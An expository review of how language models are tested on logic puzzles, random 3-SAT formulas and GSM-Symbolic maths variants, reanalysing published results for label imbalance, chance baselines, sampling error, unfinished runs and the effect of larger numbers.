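Most current language models take such tests without special training on the generator. *QMFOL* (Zheng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 2,880 generated problems with chains of 5 to 20 rules, which a language model had put into varied English. The correct answer was "true" for 960 problems, "false" for 960 and "unknown" for 960. The table shows results for four of the models.

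| Model | All problems | Answer is "true" | Answer is "false" | Answer is "unknown" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.0% | 100.0% | 99.3% | 97.8% |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning effort | 97.4% | 99.4% | 93.9% | 99.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 80.0% | 98.0% | 67.5% | 74.6% |
| GPT-5.4, reasoning switched off | 60.3% | 77.1% | 11.9% | 92.0% |

The two best models stayed accurate even on the longest chains, which were more than three times as deep as any in SimpleLogic. Irrelevant rules also hardly affected them. Adding 20 irrelevant rules lowered GPT-5.4's accuracy at high effort from 98.1% to 96.4%, while the accuracy of Qwen3-32B, a smaller model, fell from 76.7% to 50.4%.

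These scores are better evidence of a general ability than RuleTaker's 99%, because the models had no labelled examples from which to learn this generator's quirks. Zheng and colleagues note that current models may have been trained on older data sets, including RuleTaker, so this advantage is greater for a new generator.

A low score from such a model is also not enough to show that it never learned to solve the problems. GPT-5.4 got 60% of the problems right with its reasoning switched off and 97% of the same problems right with high effort. The lower score was mostly due to the model answering "unknown" on 88% of the problems whose answer was "false". If the test had contained no problems whose answer was "false", it would have scored about 85% with reasoning off.

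QMFOL's generator may also contain a shortcut. Zheng and colleagues build each true conclusion as an if-then statement and each false one as the negation of such a statement. In their printed examples, the true conclusion begins "For every food item, if", while the false one begins "There exists an animal". Anyone who knew this could probably guess many of the answers without reading the rules. GPT-5.4 without reasoning missed most of the false conclusions, so it evidently did not use this clue. A model trained on thousands of labelled problems from the same generator might well learn to use it, which would make its score much harder to interpret.

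## Language models tested on random 3-SAT

Two studies gave language models random 3-SAT formulas and looked for an effect of the satisfiability threshold on their scores. Hazra and colleagues found that accuracy dipped near the threshold and recovered beyond it. *Satisfiability Solving with LLMs*, by Zhang and colleagues, found that most models' scores fell from almost 100% to almost 0%. Neither team trained the models on its own formulas.

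| | Hazra and colleagues, 2025 | Zhang and colleagues, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Variables | 3 to 10 | 75 |
| Clauses per variable | 1 to 11 | 3.5 to 5.5 |
| Formulas | about 5,000 | 1,600 (320 per density) |
| Main task | find a solution or report that none exists | decide whether a solution exists |
| Wording | menu or lists of integers | formula |
| Strongest model | DeepSeek R1 | GPT-5 |
| Accuracy of most models | dips near the threshold | slides as density rises |

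### Menus and formulas with up to ten variables

In Hazra and colleagues' main task, a model had to return values for all the variables, or an empty answer if the formula had no solution. GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek V3 did well at low and high densities but fell to about 10% near the threshold. Adding three worked examples to the prompt didn't help there. DeepSeek R1, a version of V3 trained to reason at length, scored higher near the threshold than the other models did in the easy regions.

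A score of 10% is surprisingly low when half the formulas have no solution, because a program that always returned an empty answer would score 50%. A model that scores 10% on such a set gives the correct answer for at most a fifth of the unsatisfiable formulas, so it must usually be returning an assignment that doesn't work.

The team also counted the solutions of each satisfiable formula. Most models did better when a larger share of all assignments satisfied the formula, as expected if they were partly guessing. R1's accuracy hardly depended on this share. Its written reasoning included guesses, propagation and backtracking, but it also made errors, such as checking only 47 of 48 clauses, and sometimes stopped before completing the search. R1 was better at telling that a solution existed than at finding one, so a correct "yes" did not always mean that it had found a solution.

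Hazra and colleagues conclude that R1 shows signs of having learned the underlying reasoning, but its higher token limit may also have contributed to its better results. R1 could use up to 32,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) for its reasoning, while V3, Claude and Gemini had about 8,000 for the whole answer. A problem with ten variables has 1,024 possible assignments. A random clause rejects an assignment one time in eight, so testing every assignment takes about eight clause checks each, or roughly 8,000 in total. Writing out all these checks would take more than 8,000 tokens, though a backtracking search needs far fewer checks. However, the other models wrote about the same amount regardless of problem size, which suggests that they seldom reached their limit.

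The threshold is also less sharp for small formulas. With three variables, only eight clauses are possible, and a formula is unsatisfiable only if it contains all eight. At a density of 4, only 9% of random three-variable formulas contain all eight. The share reaches half at 19 or 20 clauses, a density of about 6.5. Srivastava and colleagues give 4.267 as the threshold for their 3-SAT test, which has 4 to 12 variables and densities from 2.5 to 4.5. At those sizes, most formulas with a density of 4.267 are probably satisfiable, so always answering "satisfiable" would score above 50%.

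Along the curves of Hazra and colleagues, the number of variables changes as well as the density, because a formula must have a whole number of clauses and so not every size can have every density. Their formulas at density 4.0 come in all eight sizes, those at 4.25 have four or eight variables, and those at 4.3 all have ten. They smoothed some curves over four neighbouring densities, which reduces the effect of these jumps in size but also mixes the sizes. Madusanka and colleagues instead locate the transition by sampling, which an evaluator can do separately for each size.

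### Formulas with 75 variables

Zhang and colleagues tested 12 models on formulas with 75 variables, a size at which MiniSat still showed a clear easy-hard-easy pattern. All 320 formulas with a density of 3.5 were satisfiable, but almost none were at densities of 5.0 and above.

Most models answered "satisfiable" at nearly every density. If *s* is the share of satisfiable formulas and a model says "satisfiable" with probability *q* regardless of the formula, then

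accuracy = *qs* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *s*).

With *q* = 0.95, accuracy falls from 95% at densities where every formula has a solution to 5% at densities where none does. The model behaves the same way at every density, and accuracy falls only because the labels change, though the drop could be mistaken for a loss of ability at high density.

OpenAI's o1 answered "unsatisfiable" more often. This lowered its accuracy at density 3.5, where that answer was always wrong, and raised it at 5.0. Only GPT-5's share of "satisfiable" answers roughly followed the true share, though it fell later and more gradually. Other standard measures did not solve the problem. For example, recall on satisfiable formulas, the share of them that a model labels correctly, is undefined at a density with no satisfiable formulas.

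For most models, the reported number of guesses did not peak near the threshold. Claude 3.5 Haiku reported a marked increase there, but its answers did not follow the true share of satisfiable formulas. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the reported numbers do not reflect a real search.

They also count the absence of a solver-like pattern as evidence against reasoning. This comparison is fair for the share of "satisfiable" answers, because a model that solved every formula would reproduce the sharp drop. But that model would also be 100% accurate at every density, so its accuracy would not reflect a solver's peak, which is in effort. The closest equivalent to that effort in a language model is the length of its reasoning. R1's reasoning got longer as density rose and stayed long above the threshold, which Hazra and colleagues attribute to the model trying several approaches before it accepted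 that a formula had no solution.

The tendency to answer "satisfiable" also appears on small formulas and on 2-SAT, where each clause has at most two entries and a solver needs only polynomial time. Es-sebbani, Marquer and colleagues (2026) tested models on 2-SAT in *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems*, writing each of ten formulas in six wordings. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters got none of the 60 unsatisfiable problems with five clauses right. On one set of satisfiable problems with ten clauses, it correctly answered "satisfiable" all 60 times but gave a working assignment only once. Qwen3-Next got all the five-clause unsatisfiable problems right, and 77% of those with 100 clauses.

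This tendency also affects comparisons with chance. Wei, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *SATBench*, turned SAT formulas into 2,100 short stories and asked models whether all the conditions in each story could hold together. OpenAI's o4-mini got 65.0% of the hard unsatisfiable puzzles right, which they describe as only marginally better than the 50% expected from a coin toss. But a program that always gives the same answer would score 0% on these puzzles if that answer were "satisfiable" and 100% if it were "unsatisfiable". If o4-mini says "satisfiable" unless it finds a contradiction, it found one in about two-thirds of the puzzles. Distinguishing this from guessing requires knowing its accuracy on satisfiable puzzles.

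### Why one study found a dip and the other a slide

A model can produce either shape without searching for a solution. The table shows how accurately three simple rules decide whether a formula is satisfiable. The clause counter labels a formula satisfiable when it has few clauses per variable and unsatisfiable when it has many.

| Formulas | Always "satisfiable" | Clause counter | Coin toss |
|---|---|---|---|
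| Low density, all satisfiable | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Threshold, half satisfiable | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| High density, none satisfiable | 0% | 100% | 50% |

A model that always answers "satisfiable" becomes less accurate as clause density rises, as in the results of Zhang and colleagues, while one that guesses from the number of clauses is least accurate near the threshold. When the task is to find a solution, accuracy near the threshold can fall well below 50%, because a model that correctly judges a formula satisfiable must still supply the values. At low densities many assignments work, and at high densities answering that there is no solution is nearly always correct, but near the threshold neither a careless assignment nor a fixed answer is reliable.

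Hazra and colleagues suspect that some models do use length this way. In one example they give, a model calls the formula too complex to solve by hand and returns an empty answer, which would count as correct if the formula had no solution. If models often give up on long formulas, that explains some of the recovery at high density.

The choice of task can't fully explain the difference between the studies, because Hazra and colleagues saw a similar dip when models only had to decide whether a formula was satisfiable. The choice of models probably matters more. *Can Large Language Models Reason?* (Hazra, Venturato and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the study, tested older models over the same range of sizes and densities. GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy dipped and recovered, while models such as Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 Turbo stayed low at high densities. Accuracy can therefore fall without recovering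 even on formulas with ten variables or fewer. Adding three worked examples raised GPT-4's accuracy as density increased toward the hard region but lowered it at densities past that region, perhaps because the examples made the model more likely to propose a solution.

The instructions can change these answers a great deal. In *The Tell-Tale Trace*, Sourav and Balwani (2026) tested Llama3-70B on unsatisfiable problems, and it called most of them satisfiable. When they told it to split the problem into cases, follow forced consequences, look for contradictions, and claim a solution only after checking a complete assignment, accuracy rose from 13.3% to 85.0%. The model may have searched better, or the last instruction may only have made it more reluctant to answer "satisfiable". Running the same prompt on satisfiable problems would help separate these explanations.

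Size and range may also contribute. The ten-variable formulas have between 10 and 110 clauses, so the longest is 11 times the length of the shortest. The 75-variable formulas have between about 260 and 410, so even the shortest looks long. A model that judges by length has a much clearer signal in the smaller formulas. Zhang and colleagues stopped at 5.5 clauses per variable, so their experiment could not have shown a recovery at much higher densities.

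Since the studies differ in all these ways at once, comparing them can't show how much each difference contributes. *SATQuest* (2025) presents a generator that can vary the size, problem type and question format separately. Testing the same models on problems from such a generator, changing one setting at a time, would give a clearer answer.

### Pairs of nearly identical formulas

To balance the labels, Zhang and colleagues tested formulas in pairs. They generated formulas with 3.5 to 4.0 clauses per variable and kept only the unsatisfiable ones. They then made small edits to each formula until MiniSat found a solution, first reversing one entry (for example, from *x* to "not *x*"), then replacing one entry with another variable, and finally deleting a clause. All the formulas became satisfiable within these three edits.

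A model gets credit for a pair only if it answers both formulas correctly. The team calls the share of such pairs the Accurate Differentiation Rate, or ADR. It is a joint-correct score:

paired score = pairs with both answers right / all pairs.

Suppose a model is given ten pairs and gets all ten satisfiable formulas right, but only six of the unsatisfiable ones. Sixteen of its 20 answers are correct, so its accuracy is 0.8. Only six pairs have two correct answers, so its paired score is 0.6. Accuracy also counts one correct answer from each of the other four pairs, even though the model called both formulas satisfiable.

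| Model | Satisfiable formulas right | Unsatisfiable formulas right | Accuracy | Paired score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "satisfiable" | 100% | 0% | 0.5 | 0 |
| Coin toss | 50% | 50% | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| The example above | 100% | 60% | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Independent errors, equally common on both sides | 80% | 80% | 0.8 | 0.64 |

The first two edits don't change the number of variables or clauses, so any rule based only on those numbers gives the same answer for both formulas and gets no credit. Deleting a clause changes the clause count, but only by one.

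Random guessing can earn a paired score of up to 0.25. A model that says "satisfiable" at random with probability *q* scores *q*(1 − *q*), which is highest for a coin toss. Zhang and colleagues report that models without extended reasoning usually scored below 0.2 on formulas with 25 or more variables, with accuracy near 50%. They interpret this as a collapse of reasoning, but a model that ignores the formula and gives one of the two answers at least 72% of the time would be expected to produce the same results.

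With five or ten variables, the best models had paired scores close to 1. GPT-5 scored 0.79 at 25 variables, which implies an accuracy between 79% and 90%, because a pair that earns no credit can still contain one correct answer. At 50 variables it scored 0.35, but only about 20% of the runs finished.

The team also made pairs of 2-SAT formulas, and GPT-5 did well on them up to 50 variables, so the number of variables alone doesn't explain its decline on 3-SAT. The length of the text may still be part of the reason, because 2-SAT formulas become unsatisfiable at about one clause per variable and so are usually much shorter than 3-SAT formulas.

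Zhang and colleagues also built pairs from graph-colouring problems. At a size of 30, GPT-5 had an accuracy of 0.77 and a paired score of 0.60, which they cite as another case in which ordinary measures overstate ability. But GPT-5 got 76% of the solvable problems and about 78% of the unsolvable ones right, so independent errors would give a paired score of 0.76 × 0.78, or 0.59. The paired score is lower because it counts more strictly, and the gap is not evidence that the model favours one answer.

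### What the pairs leave out

Pairing balances the labels, but the formulas it uses are unusual. The first experiment of Zhang and colleagues produced no unsatisfiable formula in 320 attempts with 75 variables and a density of 3.5, so the true share of such formulas is probably below 1%. When one does occur, its contradiction may well lie in a small group of clashing clauses, whereas near the threshold contradictions are common and tend to involve more of the formula.

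This could make the formulas easier or harder for a language model. A small contradiction has a short proof, but the model may search as inefficiently as Gent and Walsh's solver did.

The selection also gets stricter as formulas grow, because unsatisfiable formulas at densities below 4 become rarer. The team tested unsatisfiable formulas with 5 to 140 variables, and accuracy fell sharply from 25 variables upwards. The longer formulas were also less typical, which may explain some of the drop.

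The satisfiable partners are also unusual because each has at least three frozen variables, which take the same values in every solution. A partner differs from its unsatisfiable original in only one clause, so every solution must violate the original version of that clause. Only one assignment of values to the clause's three variables does that, so all three are frozen.

For example, the eight possible clauses on *x*, *y* and *z* together have no solution. Changing "*x*, or *y*, or *z*" to "not *x*, or *y*, or *z*" duplicates an existing clause, and no remaining clause rules out the case where all three variables are false. The resulting satisfiable partner has exactly one solution, while random formulas with three variables and eight clauses have 2.75 on average. Such partners are one literal away from having no solution, and a model may do worse on them than on ordinary satisfiable formulas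 of the same density.

These biases don't make the paired test unfair for comparing models, since all of them see the same formulas, but they do limit what one can infer about random 3-SAT in general. An evaluator could reduce the first bias by taking the unsatisfiable formulas at each size from the densities where about half of all formulas are satisfiable, though their partners would still be near misses. A useful second test would use equal numbers of ordinary satisfiable and unsatisfiable formulas from the same density. This also balances the labels and stays closer to what the generator normally produces.

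### Sampling error and unfinished runs

Zhang and colleagues used 70 pairs at each size. If the true score is near 50%, the standard error is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 70) = 0.060,

or 6 percentage points. A 95% interval extends about 12 points in each direction. With the 320 formulas per density in their first experiment, the standard error is 2.8 points and the interval extends about 5.5. GPT-5's 0.79 at 25 variables has an interval of roughly 0.69 to 0.89. The gap between it and the models below 0.2 is far too large to be chance, but a difference of ten points between two models could be.

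The 5,000 formulas in Hazra and colleagues' tests cover 200 combinations of size and density, so each combination has only about 25 formulas. When accuracy is near 50%, the standard error for one combination is 10 percentage points. Combining sizes and smoothing over densities reduces this error but causes the mixing described above.

For GPT-5's result at 50 variables, sampling error is the smaller problem. Most runs timed out, and their answers are missing. The score of 0.35 must refer to the pairs that finished, because if unfinished pairs counted as wrong, it could not exceed 0.20. Two extreme assumptions give limits for the score that GPT-5 would have had if every run had finished:

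- if it had got every unfinished pair wrong, 0.2 × 0.35 = 0.07
- if it had got every unfinished pair right, 0.07 + 0.8 = 0.87

The upper limit is above its score at 25 variables. Neither extreme is likely, but the data alone are consistent with most values in between. If the run used the usual 70 pairs, at most 14 finished, so even an estimate limited to pairs like the ones that finished would have a standard error of about 13 points.

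The finished runs are also unlikely to be a random sample. If a model reasons for longer on harder formulas, it will reach the time limit on them more often, and 0.35 is probably too high for the full set. But a run that finishes early may have skipped part of the search, and some unfinished runs might have succeeded with more time. The step limit in the 1991 experiments of Cheeseman and colleagues caused a similar problem.

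Zhang and colleagues left the 50-variable result out of their graph for this reason and reported it with its completion rate. They don't report a completion rate in the main text for GPT-5's 75-variable runs, so it is unclear how many of the 320 formulas per density its curve represents.

Counting a timeout as wrong is reasonable when measuring how many problems a model solves within a stated limit, but misleading when measuring whether it could solve them at all. Sourav and Balwani avoid this choice by recording four outcomes: a complete correct answer, a complete wrong answer, a response that was cut off or kept repeating itself, and a response that a program could not read.

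### The same formulas as graphs and packing problems

A model with a general way of solving such problems should give the same answer when the same problem appears in another form. Zhang and colleagues tested this by converting their paired formulas into two other types of problem. One is *vertex cover*, which requires choosing a limited number of nodes in a network so that every link has a chosen node on at least one end. The other is a packing problem, which requires placing objects in a three-dimensional grid under certain rules. In both cases, the new problem has a solution exactly when the formula does.

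| | Vertex cover | Packing |
|---|---|---|
| Same answer as for the formula | 75.3% | 80.2% |
| Formula answer correct, when the two differ | 73% | 53% |
| Converted answer correct, when the two differ | 27% | 47% |

These figures combine all the models. Zhang and colleagues read them as a sign that models apply stable decision rules to different versions of a problem. But such a rule may have nothing to do with the problem's content. A model that always answers "yes" gives matching answers to both versions 100% of the time. One that answers "yes" at random 86% of the time in each version would give matching answers in about 76% of cases (0.86² + 0.14²), and one that does so 89% of the time would match in about 80%. Many of these models leaned towards "yes", so the agreement rates are weak evidence that they recognised the same problem.

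GPT-5's paired scores are more informative. At 25 variables, it scored 0.79 on the formulas but only about 0.27 on the vertex-cover versions, close to the 0.25 expected from random guessing. Whatever method it used on the formulas did not carry over well to vertex cover.

Length may explain part of this drop. In the textbook conversion, each variable becomes two nodes and each clause becomes three, so a formula with 25 variables and 94 clauses becomes a network of 332 nodes and 589 links. The answer stays the same, but the model must track far more items. An evaluator could check this by comparing the model's results on the network with its results on a formula whose text is equally long.

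### Newer models and outside tools

GPT-5 is the newest model in either 3-SAT study. *Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026) reports results for GPT-5.2 on simpler tasks, such as deciding which of two symbols is more common in a list. With reasoning on, the model was almost perfect at every size, and its token use grew in proportion to problem size. With reasoning off, its accuracy quickly fell to the level of guessing. These results support treating the reasoning budget as part of the test conditions, but they don't predict how GPT-5.2 would do on 3-SAT. A program can count symbols in a single pass, while the search effort of conventional solvers on random 3-SAT near the threshold grows exponentially with the number of variables.

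Such conclusions can quickly become outdated. The 2024 study found that language models generally could not reason and argued that larger models were unlikely to bring radical improvements in the hard region, but the 2025 version described R1 as a step change. R1 differed from V3 mainly in its training and in how much it wrote before answering, so the earlier argument could have been right about size but left out other routes to improvement.

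Allowing tools changes what a 3-SAT test measures. *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026) gives an example from a different task, in which two Qwen3 models could run code. When the experimenters turned off code execution for the next step, accuracy was between 0% and 0.4%, no better than chance, even though the models could still see their earlier work.

In a similar comparison on 3-SAT, Hazra and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo translate each menu into a formula, which they passed to MiniSat. Accuracy rose to about 100% at every density, including the region where the model alone had scored about 10%. GPT-4 Turbo only had to copy each person's likes and dislikes correctly, because MiniSat did the search. Every menu follows the same template, so a short conventional program could also have done the translation.

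## GSM-Symbolic: rewritten school maths problems with larger numbers

Like the 3-SAT menus, a school maths problem asks a model to turn a story into formal steps and carry them out. GSM8K, a widely used collection of more than 8,000 such problems, requires only the four basic operations. Because its questions and answers are public, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 of its test questions into templates for *GSM-Symbolic* and generated 50 variants of each. Most of the 25 models they tested scored lower on the variants. The team hypothesised that current language models cannot genuinely reason and instead replicate steps from their training data. According to two later analyses, the drops may be no larger than chance would produce, and the variants tend to contain larger numbers.

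### One template

Mirzadeh and colleagues illustrate their method with a question about Sophie, who has 31 building blocks, 8 stuffed animals and 9 stacking rings for her nephew. She buys a tube of bouncy balls, which brings the total to 62 toys. The model must find how many balls the tube held, which is 62 − (31 + 8 + 9) = 14. The template keeps the wording but draws a new name, relative and numbers.

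| Quantity | Original question | Range in the template |
|---|---|---|
| Building blocks | 31 | 5–100 |
| Stuffed animals | 8 | 5–100 |
| Stacking rings | 9 | 5–100 |
| Total | 62 | 100–500 |
| Bouncy balls (the answer) | 14 | 85–200 |

The only condition is that the numbers of blocks, animals, rings and balls add up to the total. Other templates have more conditions, for example that a division leaves no remainder. The team read ten samples from each template and rechecked any question that fewer than two models solved.

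The 5,000 variants form 50 sets of 100, each with one version of every question. Each prompt included eight worked examples before the question, and the models wrote out their steps. Accuracy was lower on the variants than on the original questions for 22 of the 25 models and higher for three, with a median drop of 5.9 percentage points. OpenAI's GPT-4o lost 0.1 points, while Microsoft's small Phi-2 lost 11.6. Scores stayed closer to those on the original questions when the team changed only the names than when they changed the numbers.

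### How much the scores should vary

Mirzadeh and colleagues also pointed out that scores varied between the 50 sets. Google's Gemma 2 9B scored more than 12 points higher on its best set than on its worst, although the sets differ only in names and numbers. Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025), in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, reply that such a gap should be expected. Gemma 2 9B averaged 79.1%, and for 100 independent answers at that average, the calculation used for the 3-SAT scores gives a standard deviation of 4.1 points. The best and worst of 50 such sets would typically lie about 18 points apart. The reported standard deviation was only 3.0 points, so the scores varied less than this simple calculation predicts.

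The scores varied less because some templates are easy for a model in nearly every version and others are hard in nearly every version. In their answer to the criticism, Mirzadeh and colleagues give the extreme example of a pupil who always solves ten primary-school questions and never solves ten high-school ones, and so scores 50% on every test.

They use this example to defend a different standard, that someone who has understood a question should also solve every version of it that changes only the names. Gemma 2 9B did not meet this standard, and arithmetic cannot be the reason, because the numbers stayed the same. This inconsistency is a real finding that the argument about sampling error doesn't refute, but it doesn't show that the model does worse on new versions than on old ones.

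### Why 5,000 variants are not 5,000 independent tests

A model that misreads the question about Sophie will probably misread most of its 50 variants. The full set of 5,000 variants therefore gives much less information than 5,000 unrelated questions would. The published figures for Gemma 2 9B give a rough estimate of the difference.

With an accuracy of 79.1%, the variance of a single answer (1 for right, 0 for wrong) is 0.791 × 0.209, or 0.165. The standard deviation between sets, 2.99 points, reflects only the variation within templates, because every set contains the same 100 templates. That part is 100 × 0.0299², or 0.089. The remaining 0.076 comes from differences between templates. As an estimate of the model's accuracy on school problems of this kind, the average over all the variants has a standard error of

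√(0.076/100 + 0.089/5,000) = 0.028,

or 2.8 points. With 5,000 unrelated questions it would be 0.6 points. About 210 unrelated questions would give the same precision as the 5,000 variants. Generating more variants per template shrinks only the second term, which is already negligible.

The comparison with the original questions is also limited because each template has only one original. Gemma 2 9B scored 87.0% on the originals, 7.9 points above its average on the variants. Whether this difference is large depends on how one treats the original score.

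| Treatment of the original score | Standard error of the difference | The 7.9-point drop in standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| An exact value | 0.4 points | 18.7 |
| A sample of 100 questions unrelated to the variants | 4.1 points | 1.9 |
| One more set from the same 100 templates | 3.0 points | 2.6 |

Mirzadeh and colleagues used the first treatment and found that the drop was statistically significant for the great majority of the models they show. But the original score is based on 100 answers, so it could also have been higher or lower by chance. Ivanova and colleagues used the second treatment and found that, at the usual 5% level, three of the 25 models did significantly worse on the variants, one did significantly better, and 21 showed no significant change. Mirzadeh and colleagues acknowledge that their results are not significant under these assumptions, but reject the idea of modelling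 a reasoner's answers as coin tosses.

Two of the four significant results, those for Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B, probably come from a clerical error. In the published table, each model has exactly the same score and standard deviation on the variants as its instruction-tuned version, although the two Gemma versions are 17 points apart on the original questions. Gemma 7B has the largest drop in the table, 24.4 points, and Llama 3 8B has the largest gain, 13.6 points. When Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) reran both models for *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Gemma 7B lost 0.3 points and Llama 3 8B lost 7.6.

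The second treatment is also too cautious, because it ignores the fact that each original shares a template with 50 variants. Długosz and colleagues took account of this with a *mixed model*, a statistical model that gives each template its own baseline:

log-odds of a correct answer = baseline of the template + change for variants.

The odds are the chance of a correct answer divided by the chance of a wrong one. To find out how uncertain the change was, the team refitted the statistical model 2,000 times, each time drawing 100 templates at random with repeats allowed. They did this for 20 of the original open-weight language models, which have between 2 and 27 billion parameters.

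Eight of the 20 models showed a significant change in performance, all for the worse. If the variants made no difference, about one significant result in 20 tests would be expected by chance. After a correction for the number of tests, only Phi-2's change remained significant.

Even so, 19 of the 20 models in the new runs had lower accuracy on the variants, with a median drop of 5.8 points, almost the same as in the original study. Ivanova and colleagues likewise found weak evidence of a general decline when they compared seven models from different families. With only 100 original questions, a drop of this size is hard to establish for any one model. All the models also answered the same 100 originals, so if those questions were slightly easier, perhaps because they used smaller numbers, every model would have scored lower on the variants than on the originals.

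### Number range as a hidden parameter

The printed template can never produce the original question, which has a total of 62 and an answer of 14, because it requires a total of at least 100 and an answer of at least 85. The team had checked that the original values satisfied each template's conditions. This question could pass that check because 31, 8, 9 and 14 add up to 62, even though the total and the answer lie outside their ranges. Ivanova and colleagues suggest ranges that include the original values, such as 10 to 100 for the total and 4 to 40 for the answer.

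Some variants may have been generated from ranges other than the printed ones. *Multi-lingual Functional Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2025) gives a version with 72 blocks, 47 stuffed animals, 29 rings and a total of 215. The answer to this version is 67, which is below the printed minimum of 85 but well above the original answer of 14.

Mirzadeh and colleagues widened the number ranges slightly to get enough valid variants, and they report more three-digit answers than in GSM8K. They considered the larger numbers harmless because the models they checked made few arithmetic errors at that size.

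Długosz and colleagues compared all the whole numbers written as digits in the original questions and the variants. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov (K-S) statistic was 0.12, which means that the share of numbers at or below a given value differs by up to 12 percentage points between the two sets, with the variants having the larger numbers.

To estimate the effect on accuracy, Długosz and colleagues gave each question a digit load, the sum of the base-10 logarithms of its numbers:

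digit load = log₁₀ *n*₁ + log₁₀ *n*₂ + … + log₁₀ *n*ₖ.

Multiplying one of the numbers by ten adds a digit, which raises the load by 1. Only numbers in the question count, not the answer.

| | Original | Logarithm | Variant | Logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks | 31 | 1.49 | 72 | 1.86 |
| Stuffed animals | 8 | 0.90 | 47 | 1.67 |
| Rings | 9 | 0.95 | 29 | 1.46 |
| Total | 62 | 1.79 | 215 | 2.33 |
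| **Digit load** | | **5.1** | | **7.3** |

The variant's digit load is 2.2 higher, roughly equivalent to adding two digits to the question. For Phi-3.5-mini, another small Microsoft model, Długosz and colleagues estimate that each extra unit multiplies the odds of a correct answer by 0.74, so 2.2 units multiply them by 0.74²·², or about 0.52. If the model had an 80% chance of solving the original (odds of 4 to 1), its chance on the variant would fall to about 67% (odds of 2 to 1), even if only the size of the numbers mattered.

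The team then added digit load to the mixed model and re-estimated the change for variants. In the table, an odds ratio of 1 means no change, and 0.5 means the odds of a correct answer are half as high on the variants.

| Model | Drop in points | Odds ratio | Odds ratio after adjusting for digit load | Still significant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 20.3 | 0.23 | 0.31 | yes |
| Gemma 2 9B | 7.9 | 0.43 | 0.40 | yes |
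| Llama 3 8B | 7.6 | 0.49 | 0.45 | yes |
| Mathstral 7B | 6.9 | 0.47 | 0.49 | yes |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 7.6 | 0.33 | 0.59 | no |
| Gemma 2B | 7.0 | 0.42 | 0.49 | no |
| Gemma 7B, instruction-tuned | 8.2 | 0.50 | 0.58 | no |
| Mistral 7B, instruction-tuned, v0.1 | 8.5 | 0.50 | 0.66 | no |

After adjusting for the size of the numbers, four of the eight results are no longer statistically significant, but the adjustment explains much more in some models than in others. It accounts for a large part of the change in Phi-3.5-mini. Gemma 2B's result loses significance even though its odds ratio moves only from 0.42 to 0.49. Mathstral's adjusted odds ratio is also 0.49, but its result remains significant. In Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3 8B, the size of the numbers explains none of the drop.

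Ivanova and colleagues tested two models on plain addition and used the results to estimate how often each would get all three operations in the toy question right. For Phi-3.5-mini, the estimate was 86.6% with their smaller number ranges and 82.1% with the printed ones, a gap of 4.5 points, compared with the model's overall drop of 5.9 points in the original study. For the instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B, the gap was only 0.8 points. These estimates come from a single template, so they show that number size could explain the drop in one model, but not how often it does.

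Mirzadeh and colleagues checked the equations that the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B wrote in its answers. The model got 98.9% of them right on GSM8K and 98.3% on the variants. If an answer needs three or four equations and a single wrong equation makes the answer wrong, this difference would lower the score by about two points, much less than the 7.9 points the model lost.

### Is trouble with larger numbers a reasoning failure?

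Ivanova and colleagues divide solving a word problem into translating the text into operations and carrying those operations out, and they count only the translation as reasoning. Długosz and colleagues also think arithmetic errors should not count as reasoning errors. Mirzadeh and colleagues seem to have drawn the same distinction, since they chose number ranges close to the originals to test logic and not arithmetic. By that standard, any part of the drop that comes from arithmetic does not support their conclusion.

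Their definition of reasoning can also support the opposite argument, because they connect reasoning with the ability to apply known steps to larger inputs. A pupil who can add 31 and 8 but not 72 and 47 has not fully learned how to add. Larger numbers may also interfere with the translation. Długosz and colleagues cite work by Shrestha and colleagues in which large numbers led to more logical errors, which a calculator would not fix.

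An evaluator can test whether a model translates a problem into the right calculations by letting a computer do the arithmetic. Długosz and colleagues asked the eight models to write a short Python function, which a computer then ran. Phi-2 scored 60.0% on the originals and 39.7% on the variants with the usual prompt, but 63.0% and 66.6% with code. It could evidently translate the variants as well as the originals, so its 20-point drop is weak evidence of how well it understood the problems. Digit load explained only a small part of that drop, perhaps because the measure doesn't account for carries, fractions and the way a model splits numbers into tokens.

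With this code prompt, only Phi-3.5-mini still did significantly worse on the variants, and its drop was barely significant. With a second code prompt, which also asked for a list of the given quantities, none of the eight models did significantly worse.

### Longer questions and irrelevant remarks

Mirzadeh and colleagues also made the questions harder by adding one or two conditions, which they call clauses. In one question, a phone call costs $0.60 a minute, falling to $0.50 after 10 minutes, so a 60-minute call costs $31. The first added condition lowers the price to $0.30 a minute after 25 minutes, reducing the cost to $24. The second gives a 25% discount on bills over $10, reducing it further to $18. A third type of question includes a remark that is irrelevant to the answer.

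| Model | Originals | Variants | One more condition | Two more conditions | Irrelevant remark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0% | 82.1% | 64.8% | 44.8% | 22.4% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 92.0% | 88.3% | 80.7% | 63.4% | 30.0% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 93.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 95.4% | 94.0% | 77.4% |

The smaller models' losses on the longer questions are far too large to be sampling error, but they are harder to interpret because a question with more steps offers more chances for any kind of mistake. If each added condition carried the same risk, a model would keep the same fraction of its accuracy each time. Phi-3.5-mini kept 79% of its accuracy after the first condition and 69% of what remained after the second. Mirzadeh and colleagues see such accelerating losses as a sign of pattern matching. But the conditions differ in difficulty. In the phone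 example, the second requires comparing the bill with a limit and then taking a percentage. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early model trained to reason at length, lost no accuracy on either longer version.

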